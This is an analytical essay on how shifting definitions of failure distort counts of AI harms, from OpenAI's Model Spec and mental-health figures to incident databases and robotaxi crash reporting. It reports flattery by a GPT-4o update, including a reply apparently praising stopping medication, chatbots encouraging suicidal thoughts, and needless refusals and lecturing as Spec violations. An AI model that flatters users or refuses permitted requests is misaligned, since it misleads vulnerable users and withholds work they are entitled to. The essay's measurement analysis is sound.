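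Usage policies, which bind customers rather than models, change too. In January 2024 OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses, while still forbidding customers to develop weapons. A customer who translated a supply order for an army would have broken the policy in December 2023 but not in February 2024. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to prohibit political campaign content generally. Since September 2025 it has prohibited only political uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes, or target particular voters. A city council candidate may now have Claude draft an honest stump speech. If Anthropic counted policy violations before and after the change, the total could have fallen simply because honest campaign content no longer counted as a violation.

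A failure can also disappear because the developer changes the rule. When training teaches a model something that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug and says it responds by adjusting either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec is reasonable if the rule was bad, but an outsider who sees only the compliance rate cannot tell whether OpenAI changed the behaviour or the Spec.

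### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

A behaviour can also break a written rule for months before anybody counts it. *Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode" and wants ChatGPT to be less sycophantic* reported on the February 2025 Spec, which already named it as unwanted. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had earlier found it in all five AI assistants they tested.

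On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it strikingly flattering. Users posted examples, including a reply that appeared to praise someone's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to launch a sycophantic model update. The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. After the launch, OpenAI promised to add such tests and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

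Before April 2025, OpenAI's release tests recorded no sycophancy failures because none of them measured sycophancy. A graph that started with the new tests would make sycophancy look like a problem that began in 2025. To learn whether sycophancy was getting better or worse before then, someone would have to run the new tests on the old models.

### When society's view of harm widens

Developers write their rules while the people around them are changing their ideas of harm. In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that six concepts used in psychology (abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice) had expanded over the previous few decades to cover new kinds of conduct and milder examples of the old kind. He called this pattern "concept creep".

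The meaning of "bullying" has expanded to cover new settings and milder cases. Early researchers used the word for schoolchildren who repeatedly and deliberately hurt somebody weaker. It later came to cover behaviour in offices and on the internet, and researchers dropped parts of the old test, so that a single act, or one without clear intent, could qualify. A survey that asked people in 1985 and 2015 whether they had experienced bullying would partly measure what they took the word to mean.

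Haslam saw some benefit in widening a concept. It can bring neglected suffering to light, though it can also lead people to see themselves as damaged when they are not. The theory also does not predict that norms will always tighten. After the first Model Spec, many users and developers asked OpenAI for a "grown-up mode" that would allow erotica. In the Model Spec of 27 October 2025, OpenAI said it was exploring the idea, but it still counted an explicit story about two people having sex on a train as a violation.

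Changes in social norms often affect the failure count through a developer's rewritten rules, but they can also affect it when the rules stay the same. The "care" value in OpenAI's October 2026 text includes following relevant social and professional norms. If people come to think that a chatbot should never comment on a user's weight unasked, a comment that was merely tactless becomes a breach, even though OpenAI hasn't changed the text. It is sensible for a rule to refer to norms, since no company could list them all. But anyone who compares the rule's wording in two different years and finds it identical will wrongly conclude that the standard hasn't changed.

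### When graders read the same rule differently

People can widen a category within an hour without noticing. Levari, Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*. In the first of its seven experiments, participants looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, whose colours ranged from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. The share of dots from the blue end of the range stayed at 50 per cent for one group and fell from 50 per cent to 6 per cent for the other. By the end, people in the second group were calling dots blue that they had called purple at the start.

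The effect persisted when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they told people to be consistent and paid them for it. When the researchers made blue dots more common instead, the category shrank. The effect also extended to judgements with more at stake. As threatening faces became rarer in a series of 800, participants began to see neutral faces as threatening. Others decided whether to approve 240 proposals for scientific studies, and as unethical proposals became rarer, they began to reject ones they would have approved earlier.

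Suppose a reviewer reads a thousand chatbot answers a week, and each new model produces fewer outrageous ones. If the reviewer behaves like Levari's participants, milder answers will start to look outrageous, and the recorded failure rate will fall more slowly than the real one, or may not fall at all.

The experiments are strong evidence that the effect exists, but weaker evidence about its size in professional grading, because the participants had no detailed rulebook and were not told which of their answers were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions*, found that when people learned after each answer whether it was correct, the effect reversed and they missed more of the rare items. A company that regularly checks its graders against agreed examples might therefore undercount rare failures rather than overcount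 them.

Much of the grading is now automatic. A language model that sees each answer separately doesn't get used to a run of good answers as a person does, but its scores still depend on how it interprets the rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI measures compliance using 596 short test conversations that cover 225 clauses of the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking receives the Spec and a short note on what would count as compliance, then scores each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7. The answer passes if the median score is 6 or 7.

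With a pass mark there, a slightly stricter grader that gave 5 where its predecessor gave 6 would turn passes into failures, though neither the Spec nor the answers had changed. The choice of grader may also matter because GPT-5 Thinking, which did the grading, had the highest compliance rate in the results, 89 per cent. It may well have deserved the score, since Guo and Wolfe checked the marking notes against human verdicts on sample answers. But a model that misreads a rule when it answers could easily misread it in the same way when it grades.

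*SpecEval* (2025) tests consistency by checking whether a company's models satisfy its published rules when the company's own models are the judges. It also found possible faults in the exact wording of some rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had three leading models judge the same answers against OpenAI's Spec and found only moderate agreement among them. The test cases deliberately set one value against another, so agreement is presumably higher on everyday questions.

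Some of the Spec's examples would probably divide human graders. When a user reports a strong smell of gas in the kitchen, the October 2025 text approves a reply that suggests leaving, ventilating if it is safe, and calling the gas company. It treats a reply that tells the user to open the windows, unplug the stove and run to a neighbour as a violation, because specific instructions can kill somebody if they are wrong. A grader who hadn't read that rule might well prefer the second reply for its urgency.

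### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

The most closely watched numbers of this kind concern mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimated how many people show signs of distress while using ChatGPT and how often a new version of GPT-5 responded badly.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
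|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired responses, live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test, share compliant, previous and new GPT-5 | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07 per cent is around 560,000 people and 0.15 per cent is 1.2 million. The categories overlap because one person can show signs of more than one problem.

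These shares depend heavily on how OpenAI drew the categories. In the suicide column, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Details like this get lost when others repeat the figures. Gomez and colleagues describe the 0.07 per cent as people with risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal ideation, but OpenAI counted suicidal users as a separate group, about twice as large.

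Because these cases are rare, small detection errors can greatly distort the estimates. Suppose 0.03 per cent of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the detection system caught all of them but also wrongly flagged another 0.04 per cent of users. The system would flag 0.07 per cent of users in total, and more than half of them would show no such signs. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and that small differences in method can change the figures significantly.

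OpenAI calls a response "undesired" if it does not fully comply with the behaviour set out in its "taxonomies". These are detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like and which replies to them are good or bad. OpenAI wrote them and had outside experts review them. A failure is therefore a departure from these guides, and nobody followed the users to see whether the better-scoring replies left them better off.

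The three measures also differ on the size of the improvement. For psychosis and mania, the rate of failing answers fell by 65 per cent in live traffic, by 39 per cent in the clinicians' assessment and by 89 per cent on the automated test, where it went from 73 per cent to 8. The baselines explain some of this, since the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the other two measures used the August version of GPT-5. The choice of test cases may explain more. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built its new mental-health and reliance evaluations around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. A new model that was no better overall, but made different mistakes, would tend to score higher on such a test.

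Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses for the comparison, and agreed with each other on whether a response was desirable between 71 and 77 per cent of the time. How good that is depends on how often they would have agreed by luck. Statisticians often correct for luck with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If two clinicians each approve half of the responses, they will agree 50 per cent of the time by chance, and OpenAI's figures give a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If each approves 80 per cent, chance alone produces 68 per cent agreement, and kappa drops to between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI reports only the raw percentages and calls the reliability "fair".

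The improvement can be real despite that much disagreement, because if the same clinicians judged both models, any strict clinicians would have applied the same standard to each. Disagreement matters more for comparisons between years. If OpenAI recruits a different panel in 2027, and its members are a little stricter on the quarter or so of responses that experts disagree about, the failure rate could rise even as the model improves.

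OpenAI warns that future measurements may not be comparable with these, because its tools will keep changing. It is also expanding its list of failures. With this announcement, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. A later update added tests for danger that becomes clear only gradually, over one conversation or several. A reply that looks harmless on its own can fail such a test because of what the user wrote the week before.

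Figures from different companies are even harder to compare. Anthropic looks for "disempowerment potential" in conversations with Claude and reports a severe form in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them. This category overlaps with what OpenAI measures, but Gomez and colleagues point out that nobody can compare or combine the two sets of figures until the companies agree on definitions.

### When refusing is the failure

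A chatbot that refused every request would never write a pamphlet for terrorists, but it would be useless, so OpenAI also counts many refusals as failures. Under the October 2025 Spec, it is a violation to refuse a list of estate agents in Plano, Texas, on privacy grounds, to refuse to translate a tourist's question about whether cannabis is legal, or to refuse a short, balding professor's request for jokes at his own expense. Lecturing can also be a violation. A user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company should get it without an opening discussion of the ethics of tobacco.

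The same answer can be acceptable in one conversation and a failure in another. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, OpenAI wants the model to give the formula, because mentioning a bomb is no reason to refuse. If the user says they want to buy enough explosives to build it, giving the formula is a violation. A filter for the word "bomb" would treat both requests the same way and get one of them wrong.

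Some replies fall between acceptable and failing. When a user writes "I want to shoot someone", a bare refusal gets the label "minor issues", because OpenAI would prefer the model to suggest talking to somebody. Whether that reply counts as a failure depends on the threshold the person counting chooses.

A single failure rate can hide a shift from one kind of error to another. Suppose a model makes 60 harmful replies and 40 needless refusals in 10,000 conversations, and its successor makes 20 and 80. The total is 100 both times. Someone worried about bomb-making would call the second model a great improvement, while a nurse whose questions about overdoses it keeps refusing would call it worse. Anyone who counted only harmful replies would report a fall of two thirds, part of which might come from the model refusing more often.

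### Should the definition stand still?

Aviation's thirty-day limit for counting deaths works well enough because very little depends on whether it is exactly right, but there is a good case for changing the rules for chatbots whenever understanding improves. The first Model Spec appeared before OpenAI had any standard test for emotional reliance. If the company had kept its old list of failures so that results stayed comparable over time, it would have ignored a problem that may affect more than a million people a week. Keeping a definition fixed can also preserve a mistake, such as a rule that made models refuse harmless questions. OpenAI seems right to want a Spec that can evolve "without turning into an unstable moving target".

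But a company can adopt a better rule and still score its models on the old one, without using the old rule in training or to decide what the model does. If it reports both scores, readers can see how much of any change in the failure rate came from the change in the rule.

In March 2026 OpenAI published a study in which Guo and Wolfe graded six models against the then current Spec. GPT-4o complied 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent. Using one version of the Spec for all six makes the scores comparable, but it is a little unfair to GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained before some of the rules existed. Guo and Wolfe accept that this explains part of the rise in compliance, and OpenAI's accompanying post calls the effect small. Grading the same answers against the May 2024 version as well would be a fairly easy way to check how large the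 effect is.

OpenAI keeps old, dated versions of the Spec online and has put them in the public domain since February 2025. Reporting results rule by rule would also help, because a reader could then set aside a rule that had changed and still follow the others. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* proposes that developers do this for every behaviour they specify, before and after release. Such reports would be useful well beyond OpenAI, since developers around the world have begun to publish their own specifications, as Kembery, Lambert and colleagues note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (2026).

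Old models are harder to keep than old rules. According to an earlier copy of OpenAI's release notes, the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, though outside developers could still use it then. Once a model is no longer available to anyone, nobody can ask it new questions, and only its saved answers can be graded again.

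## Why a changed definition breaks a time series

The number of failures on record for any period is the product of three quantities:

$$N = E \times r \times c$$

$E$ is the exposure, such as the number of conversations people had with a chatbot. $r$ is the true failure rate, which is the number of failures per conversation under one fixed definition, broad enough to include everything that any of the changing definitions would count. $c$ is the share of those failures that the definition in use and the reporting system capture. When a company changes its definition of failure, this changes $c$ but not $r$.

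From one year to the next, the count changes by

$$\frac{N_2}{N_1} = \frac{E_2}{E_1} \times \frac{r_2}{r_1} \times \frac{c_2}{c_1}$$

Somebody who has only the two counts knows the left-hand side, and infinitely many combinations on the right would produce it.

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a year. In the first year 1,000 of them go wrong, and the developer's definition of failure captures 400. In the second year a better model gets only 800 wrong, but the developer has widened the definition, which now captures 60 per cent of failures instead of 40. The published count therefore rises by 20 per cent, to 480, even though the true failure rate has fallen by 20 per cent. With an unchanged definition, the count would also have been 480 if the chatbot had failed 20 per cent more often, or if it had held 20 per cent more conversations and failed at the same rate.

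*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) makes a similar point. If reported AI harms double in a year, systems might be failing more often, people might be detecting or reporting more of the failures, or companies might have deployed twice as much AI. Santoro is mostly concerned with exposure, which is hard to define. A hospital could divide the same number of harmed patients by its AI's outputs, by the decisions clinicians made with the AI's help, or by the patient visits during which it was running, and would get three different rates.

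Even a perfect exposure figure would not be enough, because dividing the count by $E$ still leaves $r \times c$. In the chatbot example, the exposure is known exactly and the conclusion is still backwards.

The share of harms recorded is also sensitive to small changes, because a harm must meet several conditions to be recorded. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six for public databases: the harm must be detectable, somebody must recognise it as an AI failure, a record must survive, the record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If each condition excluded 20 per cent of the remaining harms, 26 per cent would be recorded. If each excluded 15 per cent, 38 per cent would be recorded, and the count would be 44 per cent higher with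 no change in how much harm occurred.

### What the database totals contain

According to Mengesha and colleagues, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026. The OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and another 5,312 hazards. The two definitions of an incident differ somewhat, but much of the gap probably comes from how each organisation collects its entries.

The OECD's monitor starts from clusters of news articles, which a language model sorts into incidents, hazards and everything else. It processes the news in a rolling four-day window, so articles about one event that appear further apart may become separate entries. Coverage of an event often lasts much longer than four days. If newspapers report a teenager's death in March, the family's lawsuit in June and the settlement the following January, the monitor could record three incidents.

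The AI Incident Database relies on people to send in reports and on human editors to merge them. This keeps duplicates down but makes the total depend on a fairly small group. 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. If a few of the most active contributors stopped submitting, the number of recorded incidents might well drop.

Both databases also contain composite entries, which describe a pattern or cluster of events instead of a single event. For example, a news article about the rise of deepfake scams or a professional body's warning about chatbots gets its own entry. One such entry may represent thousands of harmed people or nobody in particular.

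*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much cleaning the totals need. It combined these two databases with the AIAAIC repository, applied one definition throughout, and counted later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident. That left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. Only 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor, which had listed more than 9,000 in the spring. The monitor's other entries were presumably repeats, reports that did not meet the definition, or incidents the other two databases already had.

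Cleaning up a total does not make it comparable from year to year. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, writes that after eight years the database still constantly refines its criteria for accepting entries. A chart of its entries per year therefore reflects changes in $c$ as well as changes in the world.

### How 2 became 110,025

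Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether chatbots are getting worse at handling users who are thinking about suicide. They asked how many conversations in a calendar year involve a US user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot that encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. A language model then searched the AI Incident Database for matching entries and estimated how many harmful conversations each entry described.

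It found two entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, for a total of 2. It found twelve for 2025, totaling between 10,014 and 110,025.

Six of the twelve concerned individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three described safety tests in which researchers deliberately got chatbots to give bad replies. The other three were composites: a warning from the American Psychological Association, a review of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harm, and OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The persona review and the OpenAI statement account for nearly all of the increase.

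Many people must have talked to ChatGPT about suicide in 2024 as well, but OpenAI had not yet published an estimate of how many. The figure it later published counts users in distress, whether ChatGPT answered them well or badly, so it is closer to a measure of exposure than of failure.

The OECD's monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed composites and duplicates by hand, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Under the paper's procedure, analysts should not draw a trend from a database with fewer than three matches in either year. This excludes the AI Incident Database, which had only two for 2024.

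The researchers therefore built a separate estimate from ChatGPT's user numbers and market share, and OpenAI's figures on suicidal users and bad replies.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, harmful conversations | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 | about 10 times |
| OECD monitor, harm count after cleaning | 1 | 4 | 4 times |
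| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated share that were harmful | 60% | 33% | down by 44% |

By these estimates, chatbots did more harm in total but less per conversation. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating" and give it a 59 per cent probability, with a 32 per cent probability that the data are inconclusive.

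The researchers estimated the number of harmful conversations, rather than counting them independently, by multiplying the number of conversations by the share of bad replies in OpenAI's own tests. They put that share at 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent after that. The fall in the last row of the table therefore comes from OpenAI's test results, which the researchers applied to every chatbot in the country. OpenAI chose challenging conversations for its tests, so 60 per cent is probably too high for ordinary ones. In one respect the figures are better than the database counts, because OpenAI published results for older and newer models together, as part of one comparison.

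### A crash rule that changed in mid-year

Santoro calls self-driving cars the one area of AI where the denominator problem largely does not exist, because regulators can count crashes and divide by miles. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and driver-assistance systems, which a human must supervise.

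Santoro's description is too optimistic. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far the vehicles travel, and the agency has not adjusted its crash counts for either. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that counts like these mix the behaviour of a system with the scale and conditions of its use. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, publishes its mileage voluntarily, but most of its competitors publish little or nothing.

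The share of crashes that gets reported also varies, since a company has to report only the crashes it learns about. Consumer Reports (2026) cites a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other a month later when investigators called.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed which crashes companies must report, starting on 16 June 2025. Until then, they had to report any crash of an automated vehicle that caused any property damage. Now, if nobody goes to hospital and none of the other serious criteria apply, they generally have to report a crash only if the damage exceeds $1,000. They must still report a crash with less damage if the automated vehicle was the only one involved or if it struck another vehicle or object.

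If a human driver rolled into the bumper of a robotaxi waiting at a red light and did $400 of damage, the crash was reportable on 15 June 2025 but not on 16 June, after the definition was amended. If the robotaxi rolled into the human's bumper, the crash was reportable on both days. The amendment therefore removed minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the robotaxi but kept those in which the robotaxi hit another vehicle. Anyone who compared the two halves of 2025 could easily conclude that robotaxis had become more aggressive.

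Under the amendment, when several companies are involved in one crash, usually only one of them has to report it. A tow-away now triggers a report only if the vehicle has an automated driving system, not if it has only driver assistance. NHTSA also began sorting crashes in its charts by the type of system that was switched on, rather than the type the vehicle was equipped with.

Waymo (2025) concluded that its counts of crashes with "any property damage or injury" were not directly comparable before and after the reporting rule changed, and stopped comparing them with human drivers' crashes. It kept its series for injuries, serious injuries and airbag deployments, because crashes that severe are reportable under both the old and new rules. Counts of aviation deaths also stay comparable when reporting rules change, but deaths, like these crashes, are rare.

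Even the surviving series had changed before. In October 2024, Waymo changed how it identified injuries by having staff read the case files and by including injuries of unknown severity. One column of the data file released with that change mistakenly still used the old method, so eight injury crashes were not counted as such until Waymo corrected the file in January 2025. Outsiders can trace such changes because Waymo publishes data on individual crashes and keeps earlier files online.

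Mengesha and colleagues use NHTSA's reports for another case study and do not mention the amendment. They count 537 crashes of automated vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and estimate that the vehicles drove 57 million and 187 million miles in those years. They find that the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. Their model gives a 91 per cent probability that this is a case of "mitigating".

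The amendment could explain the entire fall only if it eliminated most of the reports that the old rule would have produced after 16 June. If the true rate had not changed, the old rule would have produced about 1,760 reports in 2025. With the miles spread evenly over the year, about 800 of those would have come before 16 June and 960 after. The actual total was 1,021, which leaves roughly 220 for the second period, or 23 per cent of 960. The amendment would therefore have had to eliminate about three quarters of the reports in that period, or two thirds if the fleet's daily mileage doubled over the year.

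That would be a drastic cut, but not an absurd one. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged that only 22 per cent of the crashes were serious enough that a reasonable person might have reported them to the police. NHTSA's new rule is looser than that test because it still covers minor collisions that automated vehicles cause. At least part of the improvement is therefore probably real, but the size of that part cannot be worked out from the two annual totals.

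### Fixing the question in advance

One fix is to decide exactly what to count before looking at the data. Mengesha and colleagues propose a template called SORT (subject, opportunity, risk event, timeframe). The analyst fills in the question "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" The self-harm question came from this template. The subject and opportunity define the exposure and the risk event defines the failure, so the analyst can no longer change either unnoticed halfway through.

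The analyst then estimates exposure and harm for two periods, using direct measurements if possible, a combination of partial sources if not, and expert judgement as a last resort. If the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst is supposed to stop and report that they could not produce an estimate.

The method can work with poor data because constant errors cancel. If a database records 5 per cent of all failures in both years, then $c_2/c_1$ is 1 and the ratio of the counts is correct, even though each count is far too low. But the data source can change even when the question stays the same. The self-driving question was the same for 2024 and 2025, while NHTSA changed the reporting rule for the data used to answer it.

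The researchers had a similar problem with a question about AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. Data from the telecoms company Verizon showed that confirmed breaches at such firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers attributed the fall to noise and to yearly changes in who contributes data to Verizon, and declared the question unclassifiable.

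A narrow question can also miss new kinds of harm. A survey designed in 2022 to measure harm from chatbots would probably not have asked about AI agents deleting people's files. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same dilemma for the categories that databases use to sort incidents. Technical categories from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other", but continually updating the categories makes data from different periods no longer comparable.

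### Scoring one sample under both definitions

When a definition has to change, statisticians can measure the effect of the change directly. Health statisticians do this when the World Health Organization revises the International Classification of Diseases, the list of codes for causes of death. A revision can move thousands of deaths from one heading to another, so that a disease seems to become deadlier overnight. To correct for this, they take one set of death certificates, code each certificate under both the old and the new revision, and calculate a *comparability ratio*:

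$$C = \frac{D_{\text{new}}}{D_{\text{old}}}$$

where $D_{\text{new}}$ and $D_{\text{old}}$ are the numbers of deaths that the two revisions assign to the same cause. Multiplying an old figure by $C$ gives an estimate of what it would have been under the new revision.

The chatbot developer from the earlier example could do the same. It scores a random sample of conversations from the second year under both definitions. It finds 100 failures under the old definition, and the same 100 plus another 50 under the new one, so $C$ is 1.5. Multiplying the first year's count of 400 by $C$ gives 600. The second year's count of 480 is 20 per cent lower, which is the right answer.

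The sample has to be large enough to show the developer how much its chatbot has improved, not only that it has. With only 150 failures in the sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for $C$ runs from about 1.35 to 1.69, so the fall could be anything from 11 to 29 per cent, even before allowing for random variation in the yearly counts.

A bigger difficulty is that the ratio depends on the mix of cases. Teoh and colleagues found that 22 per cent of crashes reported to NHTSA were worth reporting to the police, which gives a comparability ratio of 0.22. The figure was 33 per cent in Phoenix and 13 per cent in Los Angeles. Applying the overall ratio to 1,000 crashes in Los Angeles would give 220 worth reporting to the police, while the city's own ratio gives 130. The overall ratio will drift as robotaxis expand into new cities. The mix probably changes even faster for chatbots, since each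 new model makes different mistakes from the last, so a ratio calculated on one model's answers may be wrong for its successor.

If no single conversion is trustworthy, a researcher can use two definitions throughout and accept only results that hold under both. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) does this with NHTSA's files from before and after the amendment, which together contain 2,450 distinct incidents. One definition of a serious crash sets an objective minimum severity, and the other is based on what a reasonable person would report. Because mileage data are missing, the paper compares the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate. In rear-end crashes above the minimum severity, automated vehicles hit the car in front about once for every eight times they were hit from behind, while for human drivers the ratio is one to one. Without a severity threshold, the amendment would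 distort this comparison, because it drops low-cost crashes only when somebody else hit the automated vehicle. This approach can't show whether crashes are becoming more or less frequent.

NHTSA could have made the data from before and after the amendment easier to compare by requiring reports under both rules for a few months. But the order exists to find defective vehicles, and the amendment was meant to reduce paperwork, so double reporting would have been hard to justify.

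### Rescoring the archive

If the old records survive, researchers can apply the new definition to all of them without needing a conversion ratio. Teoh and colleagues did this with 1,692 NHTSA records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing repeat reports left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that had not happened on a public road, had happened while a human was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. They excluded two more because the descriptions were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

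Three authors read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, disregarding the car's expensive sensors and company branding. A crash counted if at least two of them agreed that it was reportable. On that basis, they found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas.

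The three authors call this method unsustainable as the number of crashes grows. That is probably too pessimistic now that language models can do the reading. Jang used one to sort the crash descriptions, and Allmendinger and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 label all 9,001 of their incidents. On a sample of 100, its labels agreed with a human coder's (kappa = 0.92). Scoring the whole archive at once with the same model would also mean that old and new records have the same grader.

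Researchers can rescore old incidents only if they can read the descriptions. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of a crash description confidential, and Consumer Reports objects that this hides potentially critical details. A researcher applying a new definition in 2030 may find that the relevant sentence has been redacted.

The most serious limit of rescoring is that it can make a definition narrower but not wider. An analyst can discard the crash reports from before June 2025 that the new rule would not have required, but cannot add later crashes that companies no longer have to report, such as one in which a human driver does $400 of damage to a robotaxi. A consistent series across the change is therefore possible only for crashes that count under both rules.

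AI developers more often widen their definitions, as OpenAI did when it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. Death certificates can be recoded under any classification because somebody fills one in for every death, whatever the cause. But most records of AI failures exist because somebody already regarded the event as a failure. An event outside the old definition usually left no record, so it can't be counted under the new one.

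A comparability ratio from a later sample correctly adjusts an earlier year's count only if the unrecorded events were as common, relative to the recorded ones, in that year as in the sample. In the chatbot example, the developer multiplied the first year's 400 failures by 1.5 to get 600, which makes the second year's 480 a fall of 20 per cent. But the surviving records are equally consistent with milder failures being rare in the first year. If the new definition would have found only 440 failures that year, 480 is a rise of 9 per cent.

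A developer can prevent this by saving a random sample of all its conversations each year, including those that nobody complained about. Users might reasonably object, and so might the company's lawyers. McGregor observes that a detailed written record of a product's harms would help a plaintiff's lawyer, and that the companies best able to document AI failures are therefore the most reluctant to do so.

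## What would count as an AI catastrophe

An *AI catastrophe* is an outcome caused by AI that exceeds a stated threshold of very great harm. Legislators, companies, forecasters and philosophers set very different thresholds, so someone who says that AI has never caused a catastrophe may mean that it has not killed 51 people at once, or only that humanity still exists. Nobody needs a grader to recognise ten thousand deaths, but whether they count as a catastrophe depends on the threshold. By contrast, changes of definition barely affect aviation's count of deaths.

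### From 51 people to everybody

California sets the lowest casualty threshold, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and also counts property damage of over $1 billion. The enacted law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025), requires only that a frontier model "materially contribute" to either harm, but the risk must be foreseeable. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that an earlier draft required more than 100 people. The legislature halved that number before any known event had reached it.

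The harm must also result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, if a person did it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists these next to the deaths as if each were a catastrophic risk by itself, which makes the definition look much wider than it is. If a frontier model running a hospital's drug pumps gave 60 patients fatal doses by mistake, that would probably not count, because a mistake is neither murder nor evasion of control.

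The State of New York's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) set the state's original threshold of 100 people, which has since been dropped. That text also covered conduct that would be a crime of recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it, so the hospital deaths might have counted in New York if the model's mistake was serious enough.

The OECD's definition of an AI disaster has no numerical threshold. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) call a serious AI incident an "AI disaster" if it disrupts a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope" using its own resources. They based this on definitions from the United Nations and the Red Cross. Because communities differ in their capacity to cope, the same event can be a disaster in one place and not in another. If a faulty AI controller cut off the water to 3,000 people, a small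 island might need outside help, while a large city would send its own tankers.

OpenAI has two thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties, uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and states that the other document may define catastrophic risk differently. An accident that killed 500 people would exceed only the lower death threshold. The higher threshold may also change, since Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework.

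Forecasters have used a far higher threshold. Experts and skilled forecasters estimated the chance of various disasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years. That is about 830 million people, given today's world population of about 8.3 billion.

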